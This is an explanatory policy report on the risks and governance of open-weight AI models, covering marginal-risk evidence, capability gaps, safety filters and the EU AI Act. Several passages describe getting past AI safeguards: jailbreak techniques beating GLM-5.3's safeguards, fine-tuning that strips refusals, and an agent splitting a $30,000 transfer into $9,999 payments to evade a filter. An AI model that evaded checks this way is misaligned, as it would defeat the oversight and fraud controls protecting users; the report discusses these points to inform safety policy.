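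The clearest added risk is from sexual images of real people made without their consent. People made such images with Photoshop long before open models existed, and one automated service on Telegram had produced more than 100,000 by 2020. Open image models increased the risk because anyone could fine-tune one to depict a particular person, run it on a laptop, and share it with people who had no technical skill. Companies can block such requests on closed models, although imperfectly. Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk "considerable" and thought plausible defences would be hard to build.

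NTIA reached a similar conclusion about synthetic child sexual abuse imagery. It found that open models added risk relative to both closed models and older technology, because they made realistic material cheap to produce in almost unlimited quantities. Investigators now receive more reports than their systems were built to handle, which can delay help for children in real danger. Altered open models have since become the usual tools for making such images.

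These image models were too small to fall within the inquiry's scope. Stable Diffusion 1.5, which NTIA gives as an example, has 860 million parameters, and NTIA knew of no open image generator above 10 billion. NTIA still addressed the harm by extrapolating from the smaller models, but a policymaker who applied the executive order's definition strictly would have missed the best-documented harm from open models.

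For other threats, the findings in 2024 were less clear:

- **Weapons:** NTIA reported that no model, open or closed, gave more help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons than the internet did. It also pointed out that information may not be the main obstacle, because a weapon-maker needs materials, equipment and laboratory skill.
- **Disinformation:** Researchers disagreed about whether cheaper text and images mattered, since a campaign also has to reach people.
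- **Political fakes:** NTIA thought open models might add little to what closed ones already allowed. A faked recording of President Biden that discouraged people from voting in New Hampshire came from a closed voice-cloning model.
- **Cyberattacks:** Kapoor and colleagues rated the marginal risk from automated searches for software flaws as low. They knew of no case in which criminals had used open models this way, and defenders could run the same searches.

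The judgement about cyber risk has held up least well. Kapoor and colleagues explicitly assumed that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attackers and defenders. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, October 2026) reported that GLM-5.3 could use published security fixes for the Firefox browser to build working attacks before users received the updates. The model did this for six recent versions, using about $1,000 of computing power. The experiment shows what the model can do under test conditions. Showing marginal harm would also require knowing whether criminals have done the same and what they would have achieved without the model.

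### How much evidence is enough

Bengio and colleagues call the wider problem the "evidence dilemma". AI often develops faster than researchers can study its effects. Officials who act early may impose measures that prove useless or unnecessary, but if they wait for strong evidence, they may leave the public unprotected or act too late to prevent the harm. NTIA faced the same problem because researchers mostly study models after release, so proof that a developer should have withheld a model's weights might arrive only after people had downloaded them.

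Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) that a high standard of proof is not neutral, because companies run many of the important tests and choose which results to disclose. Researchers also find it easier to document familiar, measurable harms than new or diffuse ones, so there is little evidence where surprises are most likely. The tobacco industry spent decades calling for more research while people died. The paper concludes that governments should start with rules that produce evidence, such as requirements to register models, document them, report incidents and give outsiders access. Governments do not need proof of harm to justify these rules, which are meant to help find out whether harm exists.

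The counterargument is that rules made without good evidence also do harm. NTIA said restricting weights would likely reduce outside scrutiny, slow research on safety and bias, and give people less control over adapting models to their own needs. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework omits what is lost by not releasing a model and has no method for weighing benefits against risks. Even reporting duties have drawbacks. NTIA expected monitoring to burden small companies most, and compulsory disclosure could expose trade secrets.

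The tobacco comparison supports the case for disclosure better than the case for restriction. Tobacco companies held internal evidence of a harm that was already killing people, and a duty to publish it would have helped. The comparison offers little guidance on how to treat a model whose dangers nobody has yet measured. Irreversibility is a stronger argument for early restrictions. No one can recall published weights, whereas a government can lift a mistaken restriction, even though researchers cannot recover the lost years. This argument is strongest when the possible harm is very large and the evidence could arrive soon, because a short delay would then do little harm and might prevent a great deal.

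NTIA and Casper and co-authors agree more than the titles of their work suggest. Both want governments to gather evidence, and both accept that this may require compulsion. Their disagreement over what should happen in the meantime is harder to resolve, and the marginal-risk test cannot settle it without a rule about who bears the burden of proof. Because complete studies are rare, most releases will go ahead if critics must prove that a release adds risk, and most will be blocked if developers must prove that it does not. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* reports that most evaluations still do not systematically compare models with the alternatives, more than two years after Kapoor and colleagues explained how to do it.

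### How far open models trail closed ones

Researchers have made more progress measuring NTIA's runway. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first estimate for cyber abilities in July 2026, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. Its staff gave models 70 short tasks, ranging from problems for technically minded beginners to ones that require a decade of experience. They also placed models in simulated networks and measured how far each could get through an attack without help. One simulation has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours.

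On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. In the simulated networks, it matched a closed model released almost seven months earlier. AISI therefore put the gap between open and closed models at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. It was more confident in the short-task results because it had only a few simulated networks, and these lacked the active defenders and alarms of a well-protected company. AISI also thought it had slightly underestimated the open models, since it made no special effort to elicit their best performance.

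| Estimate | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General ability | 3 months on average |
| Epoch AI, since January 2026 | General ability | 4 months on average |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber ability | 4 to 7 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of task a model can complete | About 4.4 months |

Two later estimates of how far open models trail closed ones differ. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, compared GLM-5.3 with closed models for the research organisation Epoch AI in October. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured general ability and found that on 3 December the leading open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind, while the best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Because the two estimates use different tests and dates, comparing them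 can't show whether the gap is closing. Raschka's figures for individual models at release show no steady trend: 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 in 2025, and 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro in November 2026.

The measured gap is also smaller on the day an open model is released than between releases. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out and 93 days behind a month later, although neither it nor the closed model it had matched had changed. All these comparisons leave out closed models that companies have built but not released, so their true lead may be longer.

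Even the longest of the 2026 estimates is short by the standards of government. NTIA's inquiry took nine months from the executive order to the report, and SB 1047 took more than seven months from introduction to veto. An official who began a similar process on the day a closed model gained a dangerous ability would probably finish after an open model had gained it too. This is a practical reason to agree on thresholds and responses beforehand, as NTIA advised. AISI adds that defenders can use the interval to repair their systems with the help of the best closed models.

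### Why a gap in ability does not measure harm

A gap in months does not measure the difference in ability. Closed models improved unusually fast at cyber tasks in April 2026, when Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 appeared. GLM-5.2 matched models from before that jump, so it could be only a few months behind the leaders and still, as CAISI found, much weaker. AISI warned that its estimate could not be used to predict whether open models would repeat the jump. By September, Fasano and colleagues, who work for Anthropic, judged that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, had a strong ability to build complete cyberattacks on its own.

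Two models with equal abilities can also carry different risks. Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of simulated attempts, while the same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and chose the tests, but AISI also found that safeguards barely hindered its own tests of open models. Price also affects risk. A long simulated attack cost AISI about $85 with the closed Claude Opus 4.5, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, although V4-Pro did not get as far. A criminal may not need the best model if they can afford about 70 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus 4.5.

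Open models also give defenders new abilities. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a security breach, and its chief executive, Clem Delangue, told The Next Web that a system that stops one attack can stop millions. A critic in the same article called this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week and a hospital cannot. The effect probably varies by target. A large software company can install a fix the same day, but a small clinic may run outdated equipment for years, so the same open model could make the company safer and the clinic less safe.

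Harm also depends on how many people want to cause it and what else they need. An open model that matches the best closed system in biology adds little danger if the people who want a biological weapon cannot get the materials, but much more if the model's knowledge was all they lacked. The image generators used to make synthetic abuse material are years behind the leading models and small enough to run on a laptop, but they do a lot of damage because many people want this material and need almost nothing else to make it.

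## The Columbia Convening and shared safety tools for open models

Mozilla and Columbia University's Institute of Global Politics hosted the Columbia Convening on AI Openness and Safety in San Francisco on 19 November 2024. More than 45 AI researchers, engineers and policy specialists discussed how to build safe products with open models. The meeting was mostly about what other people do with model weights after developers publish them, whereas SB 1047 and the NTIA inquiry had mainly been about whether developers should publish weights, and on what terms.

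### Who met and what they produced

The hosts had already supported openness publicly in October 2023, when they coordinated an open letter, signed by more than 1,800 people, that called openness "an antidote not a poison" for AI safety. Twelve participants spent six weeks before the 2024 meeting writing a 40-page background paper that framed the day's discussions.

Mozilla's *A different take on AI safety* lists 51 participants, including staff from Meta, Google DeepMind, Mistral, Hugging Face and Ai2, as well as Sayash Kapoor and Rishi Bommasani, who had helped develop the marginal-risk test. Only three people on the list held government posts: France's national AI coordinator, Taiwan's cyber ambassador and an adviser to the US AI Safety Institute, which later became CAISI. France's AI minister gave the closing remarks. Nobody on the list worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, a Chinese developer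 or a legislature, so the convening included few of the people who write binding rules and few of the companies that would soon publish many of the strongest open models.

François, Péran and colleagues (2025), in *A Different Approach to AI Safety*, published the results:

- A research agenda with five topics: public participation, better content filters, safety tools for open models, the risks of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf), and harms that existing lists leave out.
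- A map of safety tools, arranged by type of harm and stage of work. It showed few tools for monitoring a product after launch and no open benchmark specifically for child safety.
- A map of 20 content filters. Thirteen worked only in English, and only two gave reasons for their decisions.

The French government co-sponsored the meeting as an official step towards its AI Action Summit in February 2025. François and colleagues report that the agenda informed "relevant parts" of the summit but do not say which parts, so the agenda's influence is hard to trace. A more visible result is ROOST (Robust Open Online Safety Tools), an organisation that Columbia and Mozilla launched afterwards to build and maintain free safety software.

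### A safe model and a safe system

The convening's central claim was that safety depends at least as much on the whole system as on the model. The system includes filters, user accounts, the staff who review complaints, and the setting in which people use the product. Kapoor and the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan had made the same argument in an essay that March.

*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) gives the example of a 13-year-old who receives the message "don't tell your mum about our chats". This may be grooming if it comes from an unknown adult, but an older sibling may be writing about a surprise present. A model given only the message can't distinguish the two cases, but a system that also has information about who is writing to whom might.

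Suppose a housing charity runs an open model on its own servers and offers tenants a chatbot. Tenants can reach the model only through the charity's website, so they cannot switch off its filters. If a filter fails, staff can correct it for everyone. The public availability of the weights makes little difference here, and the convening's claim holds up well.

Now suppose a fraudster downloads the same model to a private computer. Safety still depends on the whole system, but the fraudster controls that system and will run no filters. The only protection left inside it is whatever resistance to misuse the developer trained into the weights, which further training can often remove. Other defences, such as a bank's fraud checks, have to come from outside the system.

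The convening concentrated on accidental harm and on misuse by people with little skill, and left out attacks by experienced adversaries. François and colleagues argue that the debate about openness has focused on malice and neglected careless deployment and casual abuse, which cause many of today's most pressing problems. This scope is sensible for a group that wants to build tools, but it means the convening's work can't settle whether a dangerous model should be published. The distinction between skilled and unskilled misuse is also weaker than it looks, because one expert can remove a model's refusals and upload the result for everyone else.

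People who have the charity in mind tend to want rules for products, since the charity is identifiable and controls what its users can do. People who have the fraudster in mind want rules that apply before release, because nobody can enforce a filter on a private computer. This disagreement recurred throughout the dispute over SB 1047. Neither kind of rule suits both cases, since requiring filters would not stop the fraudster, and withholding the weights would also deprive the charity of its chatbot.

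Partnership on AI's *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*, which came out of an April 2024 workshop with GitHub, proposes treating reckless use and deliberate misuse separately. Product-safety rules would deal with reckless use by people who are careless or badly informed. Deliberate misuse may call for public-safety measures, such as biosecurity controls and teaching people to recognise disinformation. This would let legislators write separate rules for each problem, but it would shift much of the burden of deliberate misuse from developers to the public, which officials may not accept.

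### One request through the chain

Input filters screen what users type, and output filters screen the main model's answers. Most filters are themselves AI models. Engineers traditionally train them on thousands of examples that people have labelled safe or unsafe. The filter learns the policy only through these examples, so engineers must retrain it whenever the policy changes.

In October 2025 OpenAI released two open-weight filters, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard-20b. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), they take a written policy and the text to be judged, reason about how the policy applies, and give a decision. A gaming forum could write a rule about posts that discuss cheating and revise it the next day without retraining the model.

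Rereading a policy for every message takes time and computing power. OpenAI therefore uses small, fast classifiers in some of its own products to pick out messages for a slower model to examine. The housing charity could do the same, for example when a tenant asks its chatbot how to find a former landlord's address. The tenant may need to send court papers about a deposit, or may want to harass the landlord.

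1. A small classifier gives the question a privacy-risk score of 0.4. The charity has decided that anything above 0.3 needs a closer look.
2. gpt-oss-safeguard reads the question with the charity's policy, which allows help with serving legal papers but not with tracking down a private address. It lets the question through.
3. The main model drafts an answer. It explains how to serve papers, but adds a tip on working out a home address from social media photographs.
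4. An output filter compares the draft with the policy and flags the tip. The website discards the draft and asks the main model for another.
5. The software keeps a record. A member of staff reads it later and adds a sentence about social media to the policy.

On the fraudster's computer, only step 3 takes place.

The filter at step 2 can correct mistakes made by the filter at step 1. Suppose, using invented figures, that 100 of 10,000 requests are harmful. The fast classifier flags 90 of the harmful requests and 5 per cent of the 9,900 harmless ones, or 495. If the slower model then classifies 90 per cent of each group correctly, the website stops 81 harmful requests and wrongly refuses about 50 harmless ones instead of 495. However, 19 harmful requests reach the main model, compared with 10 if the charity had blocked everything the classifier flagged. An output filter that caught 70 per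 cent of harmful answers would reduce the 19 to about 6, assuming that the filters make unrelated mistakes. In practice, a message in a language that the input filter handles badly may well get past the output filter too.

Large platforms can build the software around such filters themselves, but a charity usually can't. ROOST is meant to provide it for organisations that can't build their own. Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly* describes ROOST as a $27 million non-profit for platforms without access to the moderation tools that big companies buy. Its projects include consoles where staff can review cases and report them to the authorities, and software that recognises known child abuse images. ROOST also tested the safeguard models before release and helped to write OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), which explains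 how to word a policy and how long to make it. Participants in the convening had asked for a "cookbook" of this kind, along with filters that deployers could adjust and that gave reasons for their decisions.

However, OpenAI warns in *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) that the models' written reasoning can contain invented material, including wording that does not reflect the policy they were given. A plausible explanation in the charity's records may therefore be wrong about the rule it cites.

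Before launch, the charity can also use a benchmark to compare possible main models. MLCommons, a consortium that develops shared tests for AI, sorts hazards into categories such as violent crime, hate, self-harm, defamation and specialised advice. An early version of its safety benchmark used Llama Guard, Meta's open filter, to assess models, so any errors in the filter could affect the scores. Another weakness is that developers can train models to do well on public tests. Partnership on AI's *AI Safety in Practice* describes an October 2024 workshop with MLCommons, where participants recommended keeping some test questions secret and combining benchmarks with attempts to break the model. They also wanted anyone who fine-tunes a model to retest it, and companies that build models into products to keep testing as those models change.

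### How accurate the filters are

OpenAI's own results were modest. When gpt-oss-safeguard-120b applied several policies to the same text, it got all of them right 46.3 per cent of the time, compared with 52.2 per cent for the company's unpublished internal tool.

Outside researchers have since set harder tests. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) contains 3,000 policies for 1,000 conversations, and the policies average 16 rules each at the easiest level and 33 at the hardest. The filter had to list every rule that a conversation broke. gpt-oss-safeguard-120b got the list exactly right in 38.6 per cent of cases when the rules were independent, 2.0 per cent when some rules had exceptions or conditions, and 0.2 per cent when the policy also used unfamiliar, invented concepts. The figures for GPT-5.5, a much larger general model, were 54.0, 35.3 and 12.9 per cent.

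Requiring an exact list of broken rules is a harsh standard, since a filter that finds five of six would still block the conversation. But not all the failures were near misses. At the middle level, the filter and the answer key disagreed on about half of the rules that either one marked as broken. The filter's score at that level rose from 2.0 to 42.3 per cent when the researchers gave it one rule at a time with the relevant context. A deployer can do the same by splitting a long policy into separate checks, although each check adds to the cost.

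Results on simpler safe-or-unsafe decisions vary widely:

- *CourtGuard* (2026) reports 91.9 per cent accuracy for gpt-oss-safeguard-20b in one test setting.
- In *SafePro* (2026), the same model detected 50.5 per cent of unsafe instructions to AI agents doing professional work. Qwen3Guard, an open filter with fixed categories, detected 10.9 per cent.
- Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*, tested nine versions of Llama Guard, Google's ShieldGemma and Qwen3Guard without further training. Their accuracy ranged from 45 to 77 per cent on a collection of conversations and records of agents' actions.

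Mo and colleagues then fine-tuned most of these filters on part of the collection, which raised their accuracy on similar material to between 87 and 89 per cent. But the fine-tuned filters they retested on material from other sources had become much worse at identifying unsafe cases there. A deployer therefore can't rely on a published score unless the test material resembles its own users' messages.

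Agents are a particular problem because they can spread harm over several steps. François and colleagues give the example of a banking agent that avoids an alarm on a $30,000 transfer by scheduling three transfers of $9,999. A filter that checks each transfer separately may flag none of them.

### Languages and adoption

A list of supported languages can also mislead. Sabadin and colleagues tested five open systems in eleven languages. They used hateful statements without slurs or insults, and harmless sentences that resembled hate, such as replies that quote it to condemn it. The table shows some results for two of the filters.

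| Language | Hate missed by PolyGuard | Hate missed by Qwen3Guard (8B) | Harmless sentences flagged by PolyGuard | Harmless sentences flagged by Qwen3Guard (8B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.7% | 8.6% | 60.7% | 26.2% |
| Spanish | 4.3% | 9.3% | 63.5% | 30.5% |
| Arabic | 15.9% | 63.4% | 69.0% | 28.7% |
| Hindi in Latin script | 40.0% | 77.1% | 56.7% | 19.9% |

PolyGuard was trained on all eleven languages, but it could barely distinguish hate from harmless sentences in Arabic or romanised Hindi. Larger filters did much better than a small one in the other nine languages but hardly any better in these two, so the gap between languages was wider for the larger filters. The figures for wrongly flagged sentences alone would hide this weakness, because they are lowest for romanised Hindi. The test was somewhat unfair to the filters, which were designed to judge requests to chatbots rather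 than hate speech. Two of the three researchers work for a company that builds safety systems.

The gaps between languages are smaller on easier tests. In *Unlocking LLM Safeguards for Low-Resource Languages via Reasoning and Alignment* (2025), the larger Llama Guard 3 scored 99 in English and 95 in Bengali on 100 simple harmful prompts, while the smallest version scored 99 in English and 76 in Bengali. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) likewise found that safeguards in other languages were usually only slightly weaker than in English, with the weakest results for resistance to jailbreaks. OpenAI tested its safeguard models in 14 languages, but it used general exam questions, which do not measure how well the models apply a policy in those languages.

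Evidence of adoption is more limited than evidence of accuracy. OpenAI names Discord, SafetyKit and Tomoro as early testers of the safeguard models, and at least three independent research groups had evaluated them within eight months of release. This shows interest among specialists, but not how many hospitals, charities or small companies run the filters in finished products, where the convening's participants hoped they would help.

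### Who should do what

The Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies, academics and civil society groups, tried to divide the safety work among everyone who handles an open model. Its guidance lists 15 measures and names one or more lead actors for each. The table counts each measure once for every actor that leads it.

| Actor | Measures it leads or shares | Examples |
|---|---|---|
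| Developer | 12 | Screen training data, test for misuse, write guidance for users, release in stages |
| Deployer | 6 | Add filters for the product, watch for misuse, act against users who break the rules |
| Hosting platform | 5 | Review and remove models, suspend accounts, take reports of incidents |
| Modifier | 1 | Add safeguards suited to the new use |

Dividing responsibility for safety works best when several actors can each reduce the same harm. To limit sexual images made without consent, a developer can screen the training data, a hosting platform can remove models tailored to make such images, and a deployer can add detection tools and a way for people to complain. Social media companies can limit the spread of images that are made anyway.

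It works less well for modifiers. They lead only one measure and support seven others, although they are the people best placed to remove a model's refusals. The Partnership on AI expects modifiers to need closer attention as their part of the industry matures. But many are individuals with no legal department or customers, and a hosting platform can suspend them only if they upload their work to it.

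Four of the developer's 12 duties apply after release: monitoring use, receiving incident reports, planning for withdrawal and publishing figures on misuse. According to the guidance, a developer may be able to see or do little by then, so copying these four duties into law would repeat some of the confusion over SB 1047's shutdown clause. The other eight, such as testing and documentation, apply before release and are easier to enforce.

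### Why the tools do not fit together

Developers at the convening said they had trouble choosing among safety tools. Several groups had built similar tools, and many of the tools did not work together. This matters more for open models because companies that sell access to closed models usually include filters in the service, while someone who downloads a model's weights has to assemble the safety tools themselves.

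Incompatible lists of harms add to the work, because engineers have to relabel examples before they can combine datasets that use different categories. One scheme that François and colleagues reviewed has 314 categories of risk, and another project had collected 777 risks from 43 earlier lists. To combine nine datasets, Mo and colleagues reduced the lists to 15 categories and had three commercial AI models label 32,460 examples. The models' labels differed for 38 per cent of the examples, and people had to settle those. A shared list of categories therefore saves some effort, but labellers may still disagree about individual examples.

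Related professions also use different words for similar problems. Trust and safety teams, which protect people on online platforms from abuse, have long worked with written policies, appeals and repeat offenders. Responsible AI teams more often start from the behaviour of a model. François and colleagues found that differences in terms, training and organisation kept the two groups from sharing tools and lessons. Even "safety" is ambiguous. Some engineers use it for harm that a system causes and reserve "security" for deliberate attacks, so an official who asks whether a model is safe from terrorists may get an answer about accidents.

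Research has a similar divide. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) examined 3,555 papers from AI safety, which focuses on risks from advanced abilities, and AI ethics, which more often studies injustice and present harm. They classed 95.4 per cent as not engaging with the other field. A language model did the sorting, and a paper on a narrow technical question may have no reason to mention the other field. But only 59 papers made a serious attempt to connect the two, even though researchers in both fields worry about transparency and weak governance.

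Better coordination among developers would not remove every barrier. Existing tools for finding child abuse images mostly compare files with a database of known images, so they miss newly generated ones. Researchers need examples to build better detectors, but possessing or sharing the material is a crime in many countries. The convening found no clear legal protection for people who handle it for this purpose, and only legislators can provide that protection.

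## The EU AI Act's rules for open models

Partnership on AI could only recommend how developers, modifiers and deployers should share safety work on open models, but the European Union has written its own division into law. Its AI Act, in force since August 2024, sets duties for developers of general-purpose AI models and exempts some open models from part of them. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, enforces these duties through its AI Office and explains how it interprets them in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). Only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation, but the Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines.

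A developer that puts a model on the EU market is its "provider", even if it is based elsewhere and charges nothing. A model is general-purpose if it can do a wide range of tasks. As a rough test, the Commission counts a model as general-purpose if its developer used more than 10^23 operations to train it and it can produce text or speech, or turn text into images or video. An earlier draft set the threshold at 10^22, according to Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice*. The Commission raised it because its examples below 10^23 were research models from universities and non-profits, which it considered atypical of the models the Act should cover. A model that only transcribes speech or plays chess is not general-purpose, however much computing power was used to train it. The test can include image generators, which the US inquiry's size limit left out, but only those trained with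 more than 10^23 operations.

### Four duties, two of them waived

Under the European Commission's *Article 53*, the official text of the relevant article, every provider of a general-purpose model must:

- keep technical documentation of the model, including how it was trained and tested and what the tests found, and give it to the authorities on request;
- give companies that build the model into their products enough information to understand its abilities and limits;
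- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, which includes respecting the wishes of rights holders who have opted out of automated copying;
- publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the training content, using the AI Office's template.

A provider based outside the EU must also appoint a representative inside it. Developers of qualifying open models are exempt from this requirement and from the first two duties.

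The Act gives two reasons for this relief. Open models can help research and the economy, and a developer that publishes the weights, the architecture and instructions for use has already been fairly transparent. But weights reveal little about the training data or whether the developer respected copyright, so the other two duties remain.

The same reasoning could have led legislators to keep part of the first duty, because nobody can tell from the weights what tests a developer ran or what it found. Anyone can test a published model again, but a small deployer probably won't. A reduced form of the second duty remains, since the exemption applies only if the developer publishes the model's capabilities and limitations and the technical means of building it into a product.

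### Licences and money

To qualify, a developer must let anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model. The Commission lists licence terms that disqualify a model, such as research-only use, bans on redistribution, and a requirement to seek another licence above a certain number of users. Meta's Llama licences include such a requirement, with a threshold of 700 million monthly users.

The Act requires much less than the Open Source Initiative (OSI) does, and its closest match among the G7's labels is "Open Weights". The guidelines may also be more permissive than OSI about restrictions on use. They let a licence forbid uses that would pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, as long as the restriction is proportionate and does not single out particular groups. But an earlier paragraph says that a licence should allow use with no restrictions except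 on attribution and redistribution terms. A developer who wants to ban weapons work can probably rely on the more specific passage, but the guidelines do not specify which one prevails.

The Commission also accepts identity checks before download, as long as they don't unfairly discriminate, for example by country of origin. These checks can't achieve much under an open licence, because anyone who passes one has the right to redistribute the model, including on a website without checks.

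A developer also loses the exemption if it charges for access to the model, offers the model free to academics but charges businesses, or makes it available only on its own website and shows users paid advertisements there. Collecting personal data in return for access counts as payment unless the developer needs the data strictly for security. A company can still sell optional support or a premium version alongside a free download. This allows a common business model, in which a developer publishes weights and earns money by running the same model for customers who don't want to run it themselves.

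### Where the exemption ends

The exemptions do not apply to a model that poses "systemic risk", a risk of large-scale harm from abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has such abilities if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the Californian threshold. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will, which may be before training starts. It must also evaluate the model, try to make it misbehave, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The four basic duties also apply, whatever the licence. Linux Foundation Europe's *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* warns that the exemptions "are not blank cheques".

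This limit follows from the reasons for the exemption. Publishing a model's weights makes the model easier to inspect, but it doesn't reduce the model's ability to help with a cyberattack.

A developer can argue that its model lacks the abilities that the Act presumes, but the Commission places the burden of proof on the developer. The Commission also says that the threshold rises as the leading models improve. A developer whose open model trails the best closed ones by several months might therefore have a valid argument, although the Commission has not said how large the gap must be. It will not accept the argument that safeguards have removed the risk. This rule makes particular sense for open models, because other people can remove the safeguards.

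Below 10^25 FLOPs of training compute, the Commission can designate a model as posing systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from its panel of scientific experts, but it must then show that the model qualifies. The Act thus uses training compute to decide who bears the burden of proof, which the marginal-risk test leaves open. It does not require an assessment of how much harm a particular release would add to what earlier open models already allow.

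Compute is an imperfect guide to the ability of a distilled model, which is a small model trained on the outputs of a larger "parent". Under the guidelines, the small model's total includes the compute used to generate those outputs if they are not public, but not the compute used to train the parent. A small open model can therefore gain much of a large model's ability and stay well below the 10^25 threshold. Developers also supply the figures themselves, with a permitted error of 30 per cent, so the true figure for a model honestly estimated at 8 × 10^24 could be slightly above the threshold.

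### When a modifier becomes a provider

The Act does not specify when someone who modifies a model takes on a provider's duties. The Commission considers that they do so only if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicative threshold is a modification that uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. A modifier who becomes a provider has to document only the changes and the new training data. But if the original model posed systemic risk, the modifier also takes on all the systemic-risk duties for the modified model.

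SB 1047 used a fixed number of operations for this purpose. A relative threshold treats small and large models more evenly, because fine-tuning a larger model on the same data takes more computing power. But neither approach covers the fine-tuning that removes a model's refusals, which takes little computing power. The Commission justifies its threshold partly by arguing that the original developer cannot foresee how such extensive changes will affect systemic risk. Developers find it just as hard to control what people do with a few hundred harmful examples, and the Commission's indicative figure leaves those people outside the rules.

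The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that those who modify a model become providers "specifically when" they use more than a third of the original model's training compute. The Commission's guidelines, however, call that figure indicative and require a case-by-case assessment, so a modification that used less compute might still count if it greatly increased the danger. A start-up below the threshold that read only the FAQ would conclude that it was not a provider.

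The two thresholds also leave a gap. Suppose a developer trains an open model with 9 × 10^24 operations, and another company adds 2 × 10^24. The total of 1.1 × 10^25 is above the systemic-risk threshold, but the developer stayed below it, and the second company used less than a third of the original amount and so is not a provider. On a literal reading, nobody has the systemic-risk duties for the resulting model. The same can happen with any original model trained with between 7.5 × 10^24 and 10^25 operations, unless the Commission treats the change as significant for some other reason.

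Some developers may try to settle by contract who counts as the provider of a modified model. *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), a note by the law firm Orrick, suggests that a licence could make anyone who releases a modified model under their own name its provider. It also warns that an open model with such terms could lose its exemption, because the licence might no longer allow people to modify and distribute the model freely.

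### Three examples

Engineers often estimate training compute as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. All the models below are invented.

A small company in Lyon trains a model with 3 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens. Training takes an estimated 6 × (3 × 10^9) × 10^13, or 1.8 × 10^23, operations, so the model is probably general-purpose under the Act. The company publishes the weights, architecture and usage instructions under a standard open-source licence, and charges nothing. It must have a copyright policy and a summary of its training data.

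A large American company trains a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, which takes about 3.6 × 10^25 operations. Its licence requires a separate agreement for products with more than 100 million users, so the model would fail the licence test. This makes no difference, because a model above 10^25 operations would get no relief under any licence. If the company had used 5 × 10^24 operations, the restriction would leave it with all four basic duties, while a competitor with an equally large model under a free licence would have only two.

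A German insurer fine-tunes the American model on 100 million tokens of its own documents, which takes about 2.4 × 10^20 operations. The insurer would become a provider if it used 50,000 times as many, or 1.2 × 10^25, which would require about 5 trillion tokens. If it could neither find out nor estimate the compute used to train the original model, the guidelines would instead set the threshold at a third of 10^25 operations, about 3.3 × 10^24, which is still far more than the insurer used.

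| Duty under the rules for general-purpose models | Lyon company | American company | German insurer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation | No | Yes | No |
| Information for companies building products | Only what the exemption requires it to publish | Yes | No |
| Copyright policy | Yes | Yes | No |
| Training summary | Yes | Yes | No |
| EU representative | No | Yes | No |
| Systemic-risk duties | No | Yes | No |

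The insurer may have other duties under the Act as the maker or user of a product that contains the model. Those duties depend on what the product does, for example whether it sets the price of life insurance.

### Writing the Code of Practice

The Act sets requirements for developers but gives few details on how to meet them. Those details are in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies can voluntarily sign to show that they comply. Thirteen independent experts led the drafting, with contributions from more than 1,000 participants, including AI companies, academics, rights holders and civil society groups. The experts submitted the final text to the Commission on 10 July 2025, according to CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). Unlike the Columbia Convening's research agenda, which nobody had to follow, the code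 contains measures against which the Commission would judge companies.

The Code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The transparency chapter includes a Model Documentation Form for the information required by the first two duties. Developers use it to record the model's architecture and size, its licence, how it was distributed and trained, where the data came from, and how much computing power and energy the training used. The form marks which items go to the AI Office, which to national authorities and which to companies building products. This helps because a developer may be willing to tell a regulator something that it would not tell a competitor. Developers of exempt open models do not have to complete the form.

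The safety chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. A company that signs it must write a framework for managing such risks, decide in advance what level of risk it will accept, and send the AI Office a report on each model. It must always consider four dangers:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- loss of human control over AI;
- cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation.

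The chapter also calls for outside evaluators in many cases and sets deadlines of 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm, for a first report on a serious incident.

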